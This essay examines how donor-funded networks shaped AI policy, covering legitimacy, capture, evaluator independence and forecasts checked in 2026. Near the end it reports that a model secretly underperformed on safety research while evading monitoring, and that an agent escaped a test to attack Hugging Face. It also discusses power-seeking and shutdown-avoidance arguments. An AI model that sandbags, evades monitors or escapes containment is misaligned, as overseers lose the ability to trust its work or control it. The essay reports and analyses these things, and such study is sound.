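California comes closest to passing the last test because it has the fullest records, including named sponsors, successive drafts and Anthropic's dated letter. A safety group, a youth group and an economic-justice group visibly influenced SB 1047 and, through SB 53, state law. Anthropic also visibly changed SB 1047.

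The networks most plausibly changed the wording of the federal and European texts. The best example is the worry about AI self-replication, which passed from the Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4 into Biden's order and the AI Act's introductory notes. Government lawyers are unlikely to have thought of such a specialised worry by themselves. Its practical effect was modest, because Trump revoked the order and the notes only list risks for developers to consider. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is an equally good example for the present-harms network, and some of its safeguards outlasted Biden's order.

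The networks most plausibly affected the timing of policy in Brussels. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties both objected that the AI Act left out general-purpose AI. This was more than a year before ChatGPT, so its release cannot explain why the issue came up. By the time the public noticed language models, the Council had spent a year arguing over general-purpose AI, and lawmakers had draft articles to work from. Governments might have noticed the gap without help, since GPT-3 was already on sale. But the Commission had left such systems out deliberately, and Slovenia's first proposed change was to exempt them.

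In Britain, the networks most clearly influenced the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers had announced it before either open letter was widely known, so the country would probably have had some public body for advanced AI anyway. The catastrophic-risk network probably had less influence on the Taskforce's creation than on its shift from building British capability to testing models for danger. Sunak made that decision, and the companies agreed to supply the models, but few people outside the network had experience running such tests.

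## Objections to the legitimacy of funded influence

Critics of the networks can object that donors should never have had the opportunity to change a law, without proving that they did change one. They mainly complain that private wealth distorts democracy, that safety rules protect leading firms, that advisers have undisclosed interests, and that the people most affected had no part in the policy discussions. Critics usually direct these complaints at the network concerned with catastrophic risk, but it is only fair to apply them equally to company lobbying and to foundation-funded work on present harms.

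### Private wealth and political equality

The argument from political equality has four parts:

1. Citizens should have roughly equal chances to influence what their government works on.
2. Large gifts to think tanks, fellowships and campaigns give a donor a much better chance than other citizens have.
3. Nobody elected the donor, and nobody can vote the donor out.
4. Governments therefore should not let such gifts shape their agendas.

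The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that foundations are less accountable than companies or politicians because they have no customers or voters to lose, and their grantees have good reason not to criticise them. He adds that American taxpayers subsidise foundations' power. In 2023 a donor in the top federal bracket who gave $1 million in cash to charity could save up to $370,000 in tax, while donors who took the standard deduction saved nothing.

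In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that gifts can damage relations between people who ought to be equals, an objection that would still stand if Congress abolished the tax break for charitable gifts. A gift can do good and still leave its recipients dependent on the giver's idea of what they need, or move a public decision into private hands. On this view, a senator's office that cannot analyse an AI bill without a donor-funded fellow has a problem even if the fellow's work is excellent.

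The best reply is that elected officials still make the decisions. Donors compete for their attention with unions, newspapers, scientists and companies, who also have unequal influence. If governments refused all foundation-funded advice, they would hear more from companies, which already employ most registered lobbyists. Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations and thinks they can justify their role by funding long-range experiments.

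This reply refutes the conclusion that governments should shut out funded advice, but it does not resolve Saunders-Hastings's worry about dependence. That worry is most serious where officials have only one network to ask, which was nearly the case for British ministers when they wanted tests for dangerous capabilities in 2023. It is much weaker in Brussels, where lawmakers heard from many rival groups.

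The objection also applies to companies and to the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which nobody elected either. But US companies cannot deduct the cost of lobbying from their taxes, while many of the gifts behind foundation-funded policy research earned the donor a deduction. Reich's complaint about subsidy is therefore stronger against foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, than against corporate lobbyists.

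### Whether safety rules favour leading firms

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this idea to technology. A few large firms stand to gain a great deal from a badly designed rule, while its costs are spread across many people who have little reason to organise. *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (Metcalf, 2025) argues that AI safety rules in particular are vulnerable to capture by industry.

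Part of the argument is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $10 million. But a charge of capture also requires evidence that leading firms sought the rules and that the rules benefit those firms at the public's expense.

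Daniel Carpenter's 2014 essay "Detecting and Measuring Capture" sets a standard of proof for claims of capture. An investigator must give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

Licensing, critics' favourite example, fails this test. Sam Altman asked the Senate for licences, and OpenAI might well have benefited from them, but Congress never passed a licensing law. The laws that did pass mostly spare small firms, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. Leading firms also fought many of the rules that supposedly protect them. OpenAI, Google and Meta resisted SB 1047, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

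That opposition is good evidence against the charge, but it has limits. A company may fight a strict rule and welcome a mild one, so resistance to SB 1047 does not rebut the charge for SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Exemptions can also shrink. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a fixed threshold covers more models as technology improves, and eventually reaches smaller firms that may be unable to comply. This has already begun to happen with the EU's threshold.

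Carpenter also describes "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens rules instead of using them against competitors. There is better evidence for this kind. Anthropic obtained amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI lobbied against high-risk status in Brussels, and investors paid for a campaign to override state laws. But Carpenter also requires an account of the public interest, which is hard to provide even in these cases because people with no stake in the industry disagreed about whether the weaker texts were worse.

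*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies also influence regulators less directly, by using evaluations, benchmarks and open model releases to steer them towards voluntary standards that the companies control. It also argues that techniques sold as protecting privacy, such as training on synthetic data, can move a company's data handling outside the scope of existing law. Biden's order fits the first argument, since it borrowed from the companies' own commitments. But voluntary practices can also lead to binding rules. Some developers already published safety plans when California's legislators made doing so a legal duty, backed by fines. The paper's argument about voluntary standards is therefore most convincing where no binding rule follows.

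Dickinson would avoid regulatory capture by writing few new rules and leaving courts to apply general law on fraud, injury and contract. This would leave lobbyists with little rulemaking to influence, but lawsuits also favour the party with more money, and courts award damages only after the harm has occurred.

The capture argument can also apply to rules on present harms. Auditing firms gain when a law requires bias audits, and creative industries lobbied for the AI Act's copyright duties. The foundations that pay for research on discrimination have no comparable business to protect. Most donors concerned with catastrophic risk don't either, but a few invested in AI companies.

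### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Someone who gives or pays for advice has a conflict of interest if they could gain from a particular answer. Because this can happen without bad faith, professions ask members to declare conflicts whether or not they feel biased. The objection to Dustin Moskovitz is that he funded advice on AI policy while owning part of an AI company, and that officials who took the advice often had no way of knowing this.

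Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were among Anthropic's first investors. A *New York Times* article of 19 November 2026, excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), reports that Moskovitz was also a non-voting board observer. The couple held the shares personally until early 2025. While they did, the United States adopted its chip export controls, Biden issued his executive order, and Horizon placed its first fellows.

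They then transferred the stake to a non-profit so that they would not profit from selling it. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the non-profit. The newspaper gave no exact sum but put the stake's present value in the billions of dollars, so the earlier figure of about $500 million is badly out of date. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). At that price, 0.1% of the company is worth $1.75 billion.

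In Moskovitz's defence, he has given up the personal gain, and his largest early grants for AI policy came before Anthropic existed. On the day of the listing, he also told the newspaper that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", which an investor hoping for a higher share price would be unlikely to say.

Personal enrichment is therefore a poor explanation of his giving. But the transfer did not solve the disclosure problem. A charity that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Outsiders do not know which charity it is, so they cannot check whether it supports groups that advise governments on rules for Anthropic.

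This kind of tie will become more common. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The pledges are voluntary and revocable, and their value depends on the share price (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that money for scrutinising AI companies will increasingly rise and fall with those companies' value. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its agents attacked Hugging Face, already has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

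Company lobbyists have a larger conflict of interest, but officials know who employs them. Foundations that work on present harms fall in between. Large endowments usually invest across the stock market, so Ford and MacArthur probably own shares in Microsoft, Google or Nvidia. Those shares would be a small part of each portfolio and give a weaker motive than an early stake in one company, but the same disclosure rule should cover them.

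### Whether METR and other evaluators are independent

In 2026 the argument over conflicts of interest shifted from advisers to evaluators, the organisations that test AI models for danger. That September, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators much the same access to Anthropic as employees have. He gave the example of METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team.

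Several definitions of independence soon circulated. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 evaluation organisations, published an open letter that month. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) requires that AI companies neither own nor govern an evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and make no payment that depends on its findings. The evaluator must also keep full editorial control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets similar conditions, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company.

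Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture had also announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. The forum's letter would rule out that partnership if it counts as significant business.

METR has a much better claim to financial independence. It states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes from donations from foundations and individuals, and from a small contract with the EU's AI Office. However, it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses.

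Critics answer that money is only one kind of tie. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff to act as a check on Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

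*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman suggests that readers ask how they would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. His test, borrowed from METR's conflict policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

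In a second article, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluation that the forum published in December 2025. He found several gaps:

- Evaluators must say whether they work for the company at the time of the assessment, but not whether they left recently or have a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.
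- The company under assessment may not control the evaluator, but nothing expressly prevents a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026.
- Donors to an evaluator may hold stakes in AI companies without anyone disclosing them.

One person who assessed Anthropic that autumn was discussing a job there at the time, yet the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR evidently told readers more than the standard required. He does not identify a finding that any of these ties changed. His argument is about whether the public has reason to trust the system, and the gaps are enough to support that argument.

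Evaluators can reply that few people know how to test frontier models, and most of them learned by working in or near the companies. Strict rules on past employment might leave nobody to do the work. METR also tries to mark where nonpublic evidence has influenced its conclusions, as in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report.

METR does not depend on Anthropic for money, but it falls short of the standard accountants apply to auditors. Its dependence on companies for access is a greater weakness than its donors' distant interests. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but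 Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms were narrower than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Changing donors would not make evaluators much more independent as long as companies decide who gets access and what they see.

Ties to technology companies matter here as well as ties to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman mentions the Center for Democracy and Technology as a forum member outside the effective altruism network. The center works largely on civil liberties and present harms, and it has long accepted donations from large technology companies. Judged by direct funding, METR is the more independent of the two.

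### Who was missing from the rooms

Another objection is that people who will live under a policy should have a say in which problems it addresses, and many were excluded. Unions and civil-rights groups had few seats at Bletchley Park, and none of their representatives testified at Senator Blumenthal's AI hearings. Tenants, job applicants and benefit claimants whom software had rejected were even less represented. Critics add that funding for work on catastrophic risk helped cause this exclusion.

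AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, made the case most fully. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the "outsized resources" behind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research.

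Loi and colleagues object mainly to how longtermists calculate the expected benefit of preventing a disaster, which is to multiply its probability by the number of people it would affect. If that number includes every future generation, even a tiny probability produces a total that no present injustice can match. The probability comes from surveys of expert opinion, since nobody can observe how often such a disaster happens. They conclude that the method looks neutral but pushes aside rights and dignity, which it cannot count. They add that rights violations might themselves lead to catastrophe by eroding democracy until governments can no longer co-operate, and that longtermists tend to neglect this path because it is hard to model.

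Concern about catastrophe does not depend on future generations, which is the best reply to the charge that only longtermist arithmetic could justify the spending. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a large effort on any ordinary view of public safety. Governments also plan for nuclear war without knowing its frequency. This argument does not show that the 1 per cent estimate is right, or how much attention a government should take from other problems.

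Loi and colleagues also argue that a focus on distant risks suits companies because it does not threaten their present profits. That was plausible in 2023, but companies and investors have since spent heavily to defeat bills about catastrophic risk. Loi and colleagues cite Senator Heinrich's Open Philanthropy fellow as evidence of influence, because the fellow arrived before Chuck Schumer made Heinrich a co-host of the forums. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which explains Schumer's choice better.

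The people most affected by AI were largely absent, and that was a failing. The evidence that donors caused it is weak, because officials chose whom to invite and could have invited more people. Money mattered indirectly, by ensuring that some groups always had a prepared expert available when an official called.

This objection applies at least as strongly to company lobbying, since companies filled more seats than anyone else. Groups working on present harms only partly remedy the problem. AlgorithmWatch also depends largely on foundation grants, and rejected tenants have no vote on what AlgorithmWatch or a Ford grantee says on their behalf. Unions have a stronger claim to represent people because their members pay for them and elect their leaders.

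### What a funder's motive can show

In many of these disputes, people confuse who paid for a claim with whether it is true. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and finding that out requires testing the model.

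Motive does affect how much weight to give a report that nobody can check. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. An impartial tester would report danger 80 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it were safe. After such a report, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

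Now suppose that the tester's donors want alarming results, and that the tester would report danger 80 per cent of the time in either case:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.10

The warning in the biased report gives the officials no reason to think the model is either more dangerous or safer than they already believed. The same is true of a safety finding from a company-funded tester who would call any model safe.

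Outsiders do not have to trust a researcher's funders when they can repeat the work. Other researchers could check Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's findings on facial analysis by running the same test. Evaluators inside Anthropic need much more trust because they see material that the public cannot.

Funding can also mislead officials without producing any false statements. If a donor pays for ten accurate studies of pathogens and none of tenant screening, officials get a true but lopsided picture. This effect matters more for agenda-setting than false statements do, and checking each study for errors would not reveal it.

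### Remedies

Proposals for reform often promise to restore "independence" in general, but each one deals with a different problem.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Funding disclosure | Hidden donors and shareholdings | Unequal money; dependence on access |
| Recusal | Decisions by people who stand to gain | Bias in which experts exist at all |
| Balanced panels | Missing groups and one-sided advice | Unequal resources to prepare; private meetings |
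| Pooled or public funding | Evaluators' dependence on one company or donor | Social ties; control over access, unless law grants it |
| In-house government expertise | Officials' dependence on outside staff | Political pressure; staff who leave for industry |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and would have prevented much of the suspicion around Horizon and RAND. To be useful, it has to cover the organisation that pays an adviser, that organisation's large donors, and the donors' main investments in the AI industry. The current rules for congressional fellows require disclosure of only the sponsor. It would be enough to have the same short form for a Microsoft-funded fellow, a Horizon fellow and a witness from a Ford-funded institute.

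Experts can recuse themselves from a decision and still contribute their knowledge. Bak-Coleman describes the rules of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with ties to a company or its competitor join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Under such a rule, Jason Matheny could have advised the White House on biological weapons while he was an Anthropic trustee and left the reporting requirements for AI developers to others.

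Pooling money helps only if the funders are varied, because foundations with the same priorities add no new point of view. If a levy on all frontier developers paid for evaluations and a public body chose the evaluator, no company could pick or dismiss its own. Ball proposes instead that government license several competing private overseers. Developers could opt into oversight by one of them in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Competition might keep costs down and spread new methods quickly, but it would also tempt overseers to attract clients by being lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this.

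In-house expertise addresses Saunders-Hastings's objection most directly, because officials who can judge a claim for themselves depend less on whoever brings it. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build such a staff. The main risk is that a minister can change the institute's priorities with one announcement, as one did in removing bias from the list. A government that wanted the institute to monitor both bias and security risks would have to write both into its legal mandate and pay enough to keep staff who understand them.

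## What governments gained in knowledge

Officials needed outside advice on frontier AI in 2023 because few of their own staff understood it. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants that June, and only one, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. He had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join in April.

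The American government had a similar shortage. Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, who led the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), wrote in their *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that the government's most conspicuous AI deficit was its lack of skilled people. Figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* imply that only two of 281 new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities took government jobs in 2021, and nine of 442 in 2024. About two-thirds of the 2024 group joined companies.

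These numbers somewhat overstate the shortage. Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, counted researchers in only one department, leaving out the intelligence agencies, and wanted to show how much he had improved matters. Writing a rule on tenant screening also requires lawyers and statisticians more than people who can train a language model. The shortage was worst in testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

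Companies could use government's shortage of AI expertise as an argument against regulation. Schmidt said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get AI right, and Hogarth quoted the remark as a reason to hire. By September his researchers had more than 50 years of combined frontier AI experience. Hogarth (2023) reported that by the end of October they had 150 years of experience and were working with 11 partner organisations. UK AISI (2024) reported more than 30 technical researchers the following spring.

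The network concerned with catastrophic risk made this growth much easier. Some early recruits came from DeepMind and Microsoft, but others came from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, all of which had Open Philanthropy grants. The Alignment Research Center's evaluators had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for the ability to copy themselves, so the Taskforce did not have to invent a method. The Taskforce also sought help outside this network. Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits led work on cyber risks, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways to govern technology, lent its two founders to develop tests of social effects.

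### Lobbying as a subsidy

Officials can accept such help without changing their minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) seeks to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if lobbying meant buying votes or winning arguments. It argues that legislators care about many issues but lack the time and staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist specialises in one, so a few hours of the lobbyist's analysis, drafting or political intelligence can save an ally much more work.

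The effect depends on how the help arrives. A simple grant, such as a finished speech, frees time that the office can spend on anything. A matching grant is help that the office can use only by putting in its own effort, such as an offer to develop an amendment with a member of staff. Suppose that an hour of the lobbyist's work is as productive as an hour of the office's. For small amounts of help, the model then gives the extra work done on the lobbyist's issue per hour of help:

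simple grant: *a*

matching grant: *a* + *σ*(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of its time that the office already gives the issue, and *σ* measures how readily it switches between issues. If an office spends 10 per cent of its time on AI, an hour of simple help adds only six minutes of AI work, because the office uses the other 54 minutes elsewhere. If *σ* is 1, an hour of matched help adds a full hour. If *σ* is 2, it adds 1.9 hours, because staff drop other work to take up the offer.

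Congressional fellows seem to fall between the two. Two Horizon fellows in the Senate worked largely on biotechnology or semiconductors, so their host offices could direct the help to their own priorities. RAND's draft text for Biden's order was closer to a matching grant, since it was useful only to officials writing rules on frontier AI.

The model also explains why think tanks that can't offer votes or campaign money get meetings: they offer research that like-minded offices want for their own purposes. Hall and Deardorff still see a harm in the practice. They write, "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." Groups that can afford to help get more of a legislator's effort, and the people whose problems get less attention as a result never find out.

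Two of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI badly. Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can easily tell what a group wants, which is harder when its money comes through donor-advised funds. They also assume that the official already has a goal to subsidise. Senator Richard Blumenthal had one once he proposed licences, but Rishi Sunak's ministers hardly had one when they published their white paper in March 2023. Advice that gave the ministers a new goal was persuasion rather than a subsidy, and they had few staff who could judge whether it was sound.

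### Research that companies and governments neglected

In *Just Giving*, Rob Reich defends foundations on the grounds that they can fund experiments that may take decades or fail. Companies want returns within a few years, and politicians want results before the next election, but foundations face neither pressure. Reich thinks this makes their lack of accountability an advantage, provided they take real risks and let the public decide, through democratic institutions, whether to adopt the results.

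The early grants for AI safety fit this argument. When the Future of Life Institute distributed Elon Musk's money in 2015, few public agencies had any programme on keeping advanced AI under control. Private donors supported the subject for eight years before a large public funder, the US National Science Foundation, opened a programme on the safety of learning systems in 2023. Open Philanthropy provided part of the money for that programme. Private grants also helped research on present harms, because companies had little reason to pay outsiders to find bias in their products.

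Reich's argument gives less support to campaigning. A grant to test whether a model can copy itself pays for discovery, but when Good Ventures added "advocacy" to its description of the Center for AI Safety's work, it was also paying to influence the decision that Reich would leave to the public. The Ford Foundation does the same when it supports groups that campaign against facial recognition. By 2023, AI companies also had their own safety teams, so foundations could no longer claim that the market entirely ignored AI safety.

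### Six claims checked in late 2026

Enough time has passed to check the accuracy of some of the advice. The table lists six claims from policy documents of 2016 to 2023. One comes from the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a risk paper prepared for the Bletchley Park summit. Six hand-picked claims are not enough to score either network, but they show what kinds of advice have held up.

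| Claim | Document | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will mostly amplify existing threats and speed them up | UK risk paper, 2023 | Borne out |
| AI could make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons | Biden's executive order, 2023 | Undecided |
| AI could evade human control through deception | Biden's executive order, 2023 | Borne out on a small scale |
| Automated systems discriminate in hiring and housing | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | Borne out |
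| Automation will hurt lower-wage jobs most | White House report, 2016 | Not borne out so far |
| Human-level general AI is at least decades away | White House report, 2016 | Undecided |

The claim about threats has held up best. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. The British paper had forecast a sharp increase by 2025, so its date may have been too early. Some attackers used cheap open models. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) had said such models would almost certainly keep improving behind the frontier. The safety network does not deserve all the credit, because the US government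 had already written in 2016 that AI would play a growing part in cyberattack and defence.

The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This counts against Jeff Alstott's warning to the Senate in 2023 that AI might soon let a lone attacker cause a pandemic. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and 153 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, but a model that does well on that test could still be little help to a novice carrying them out.

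Concern about deception came mainly from the catastrophic-risk network and sounded speculative in 2016. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when researchers described the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when they described it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to detect this. Four months earlier, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

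Neither event comes close to the disaster the network fears. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 and agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low that July. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, more than to safeguards or alignment training. Nobody yet knows whether those safeguards would hold for much more capable systems.

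The Blueprint's claim about discrimination was the safest of the six because it described harms that researchers had already measured. Later evidence supports it. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three language models that rank job applications and found that the models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of comparisons. That November, a court approved a settlement of more than $2 million between SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, and renters who said that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, so the settlement is weaker evidence than the experiment.

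In 2016, the White House's economic advisers expected automation to harm lower-wage jobs most and to widen the gap between more and less educated workers. They were thinking partly of driverless vehicles. Language models have instead proved most useful in office work, and Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) estimated that higher-paid occupations were more exposed to them. The forecast could still come true, because exposure does not always lead to job loss and customer-service workers are exposed too.

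The White House also based its forecast about general AI on what it called the consensus of private-sector experts. In a passage reproduced by MIRI, officials described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI and saw little progress in crossing it. Nobody can confirm the forecast before 2036, but its reasoning has already held up poorly. The same general-purpose models now write software, prove new theorems and help to carry out cyberattacks. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave legislators more reason to prepare when he cited to the House of Commons that year an expert survey that put the chance of human-level AI in the 2020s at 10 per cent.

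The two weakest claims came from government economists and the industry consensus, not from either funded network. This is some evidence that officials gained by listening to people outside that consensus. But the networks' record is mixed, because the warning about biological weapons, which did much to shape Biden's order, remains unconfirmed.

### How the safety community forms its beliefs

Officials who relied on the safety network also adopted its ways of thinking. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described these in a 2024 study of the field's "epistemic culture", meaning how a community produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They examined four activities: community-building through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university group, get career advice from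 an organisation that shares its concerns, publish on a forum and then take a job in an AI company or a policy institute. Each activity brings people into the others, and they learn which questions the field considers important.

Ahmed and colleagues show how a belief can spread through such a community with little outside criticism. They do not show that the belief is false. They also chose not to study researchers who work on AI's present harms in the same depth, so the study cannot establish that either network is more closed than the other. Academic departments and civil-rights groups also recruit people who share their assumptions, and safety researchers and ethics researchers each work mostly within their own group.

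Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many researchers post their work first on LessWrong, a forum for the rationalist community, or on the AI Alignment Forum, where new members must win the trust of existing ones even if they work professionally on alignment. David Krueger, who helped plan the British Taskforce's research, reported in 2023 that colleagues gave three reasons for avoiding academic journals and conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

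This leads to some mistakes. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, kept rediscovering existing methods. Another group of researchers compared experiments on "scheming", in which an AI hides its aims, with studies in the 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language. They argued that a small set of authors who already expect rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Funders, researchers and company staff also share donors and friends, so one person's doubts may never reach the committee deciding on another's grant.

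Safety researchers have good answers to some of this criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time newer models are out. Researchers across machine learning now rely on preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Peer review in computer science also has its own problems, including overworked reviewers who use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Forum discussion can be quick, detailed and fair. Until recently, most academics dismissed AI safety as a fringe concern, so safety researchers had little choice but to build their own institutions.

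These replies justify publishing quickly, but they don't justify avoiding outside criticism. Anyone can check a preprint, but a sceptic is less likely to check work shared in a forum whose members choose one another. Transformer's criticism comes from within the network, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Company researchers have a different problem. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff needed much less evidence to publish a claim about AI's promise than one about its dangers.

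Officials can also adopt a network's definitions without noticing. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the Blueprint treated safety as preventing harm, including discrimination, from ordinary use of a system. California's SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other, so when a minister asks an expert panel whether a model is safe, the answer depends partly on who chose the panel.

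### A challenge to the power-seeking argument

Philosophers have also questioned one of the main arguments behind the fear of losing control. Joe Carlsmith set it out in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, so the leading donor's own staff produced one of the field's central texts. He argued that, by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
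3. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost power altogether.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the idea behind the third and fourth steps, which is that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue it, because agents usually have several goals at once. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank to get it, even if they could escape punishment. And an agent that seeks some power may still not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is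 what Carlsmith's conclusion requires.

Defenders point to systems that learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that such systems were very simple, and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

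Defenders also cite a mathematical result from 2021, when Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in a simplified model, most ways of assigning value to possible outcomes favour keeping options open. A system that has been shut down has only one future, so under most of these assignments it does better to stay on. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about which values training will produce by counting the possible ones. A person could do many terrible things to an old woman, such as robbing her, but it isn't luck that a decent person prefers to help her across the road. He adds that if the number of options were what mattered, designers could offer a system a huge set of harmless ones that it could never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep.

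GPT-4o's answer is the weakest part of his case, because a model's output about what it would do is poor evidence of what it will do. GPT-6 Astra held back work without any disclosure, but OpenAI linked that behaviour to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, which is quite different from seeking power. The new evidence therefore supports the worry about hidden behaviour more than the argument Thorstad criticises.

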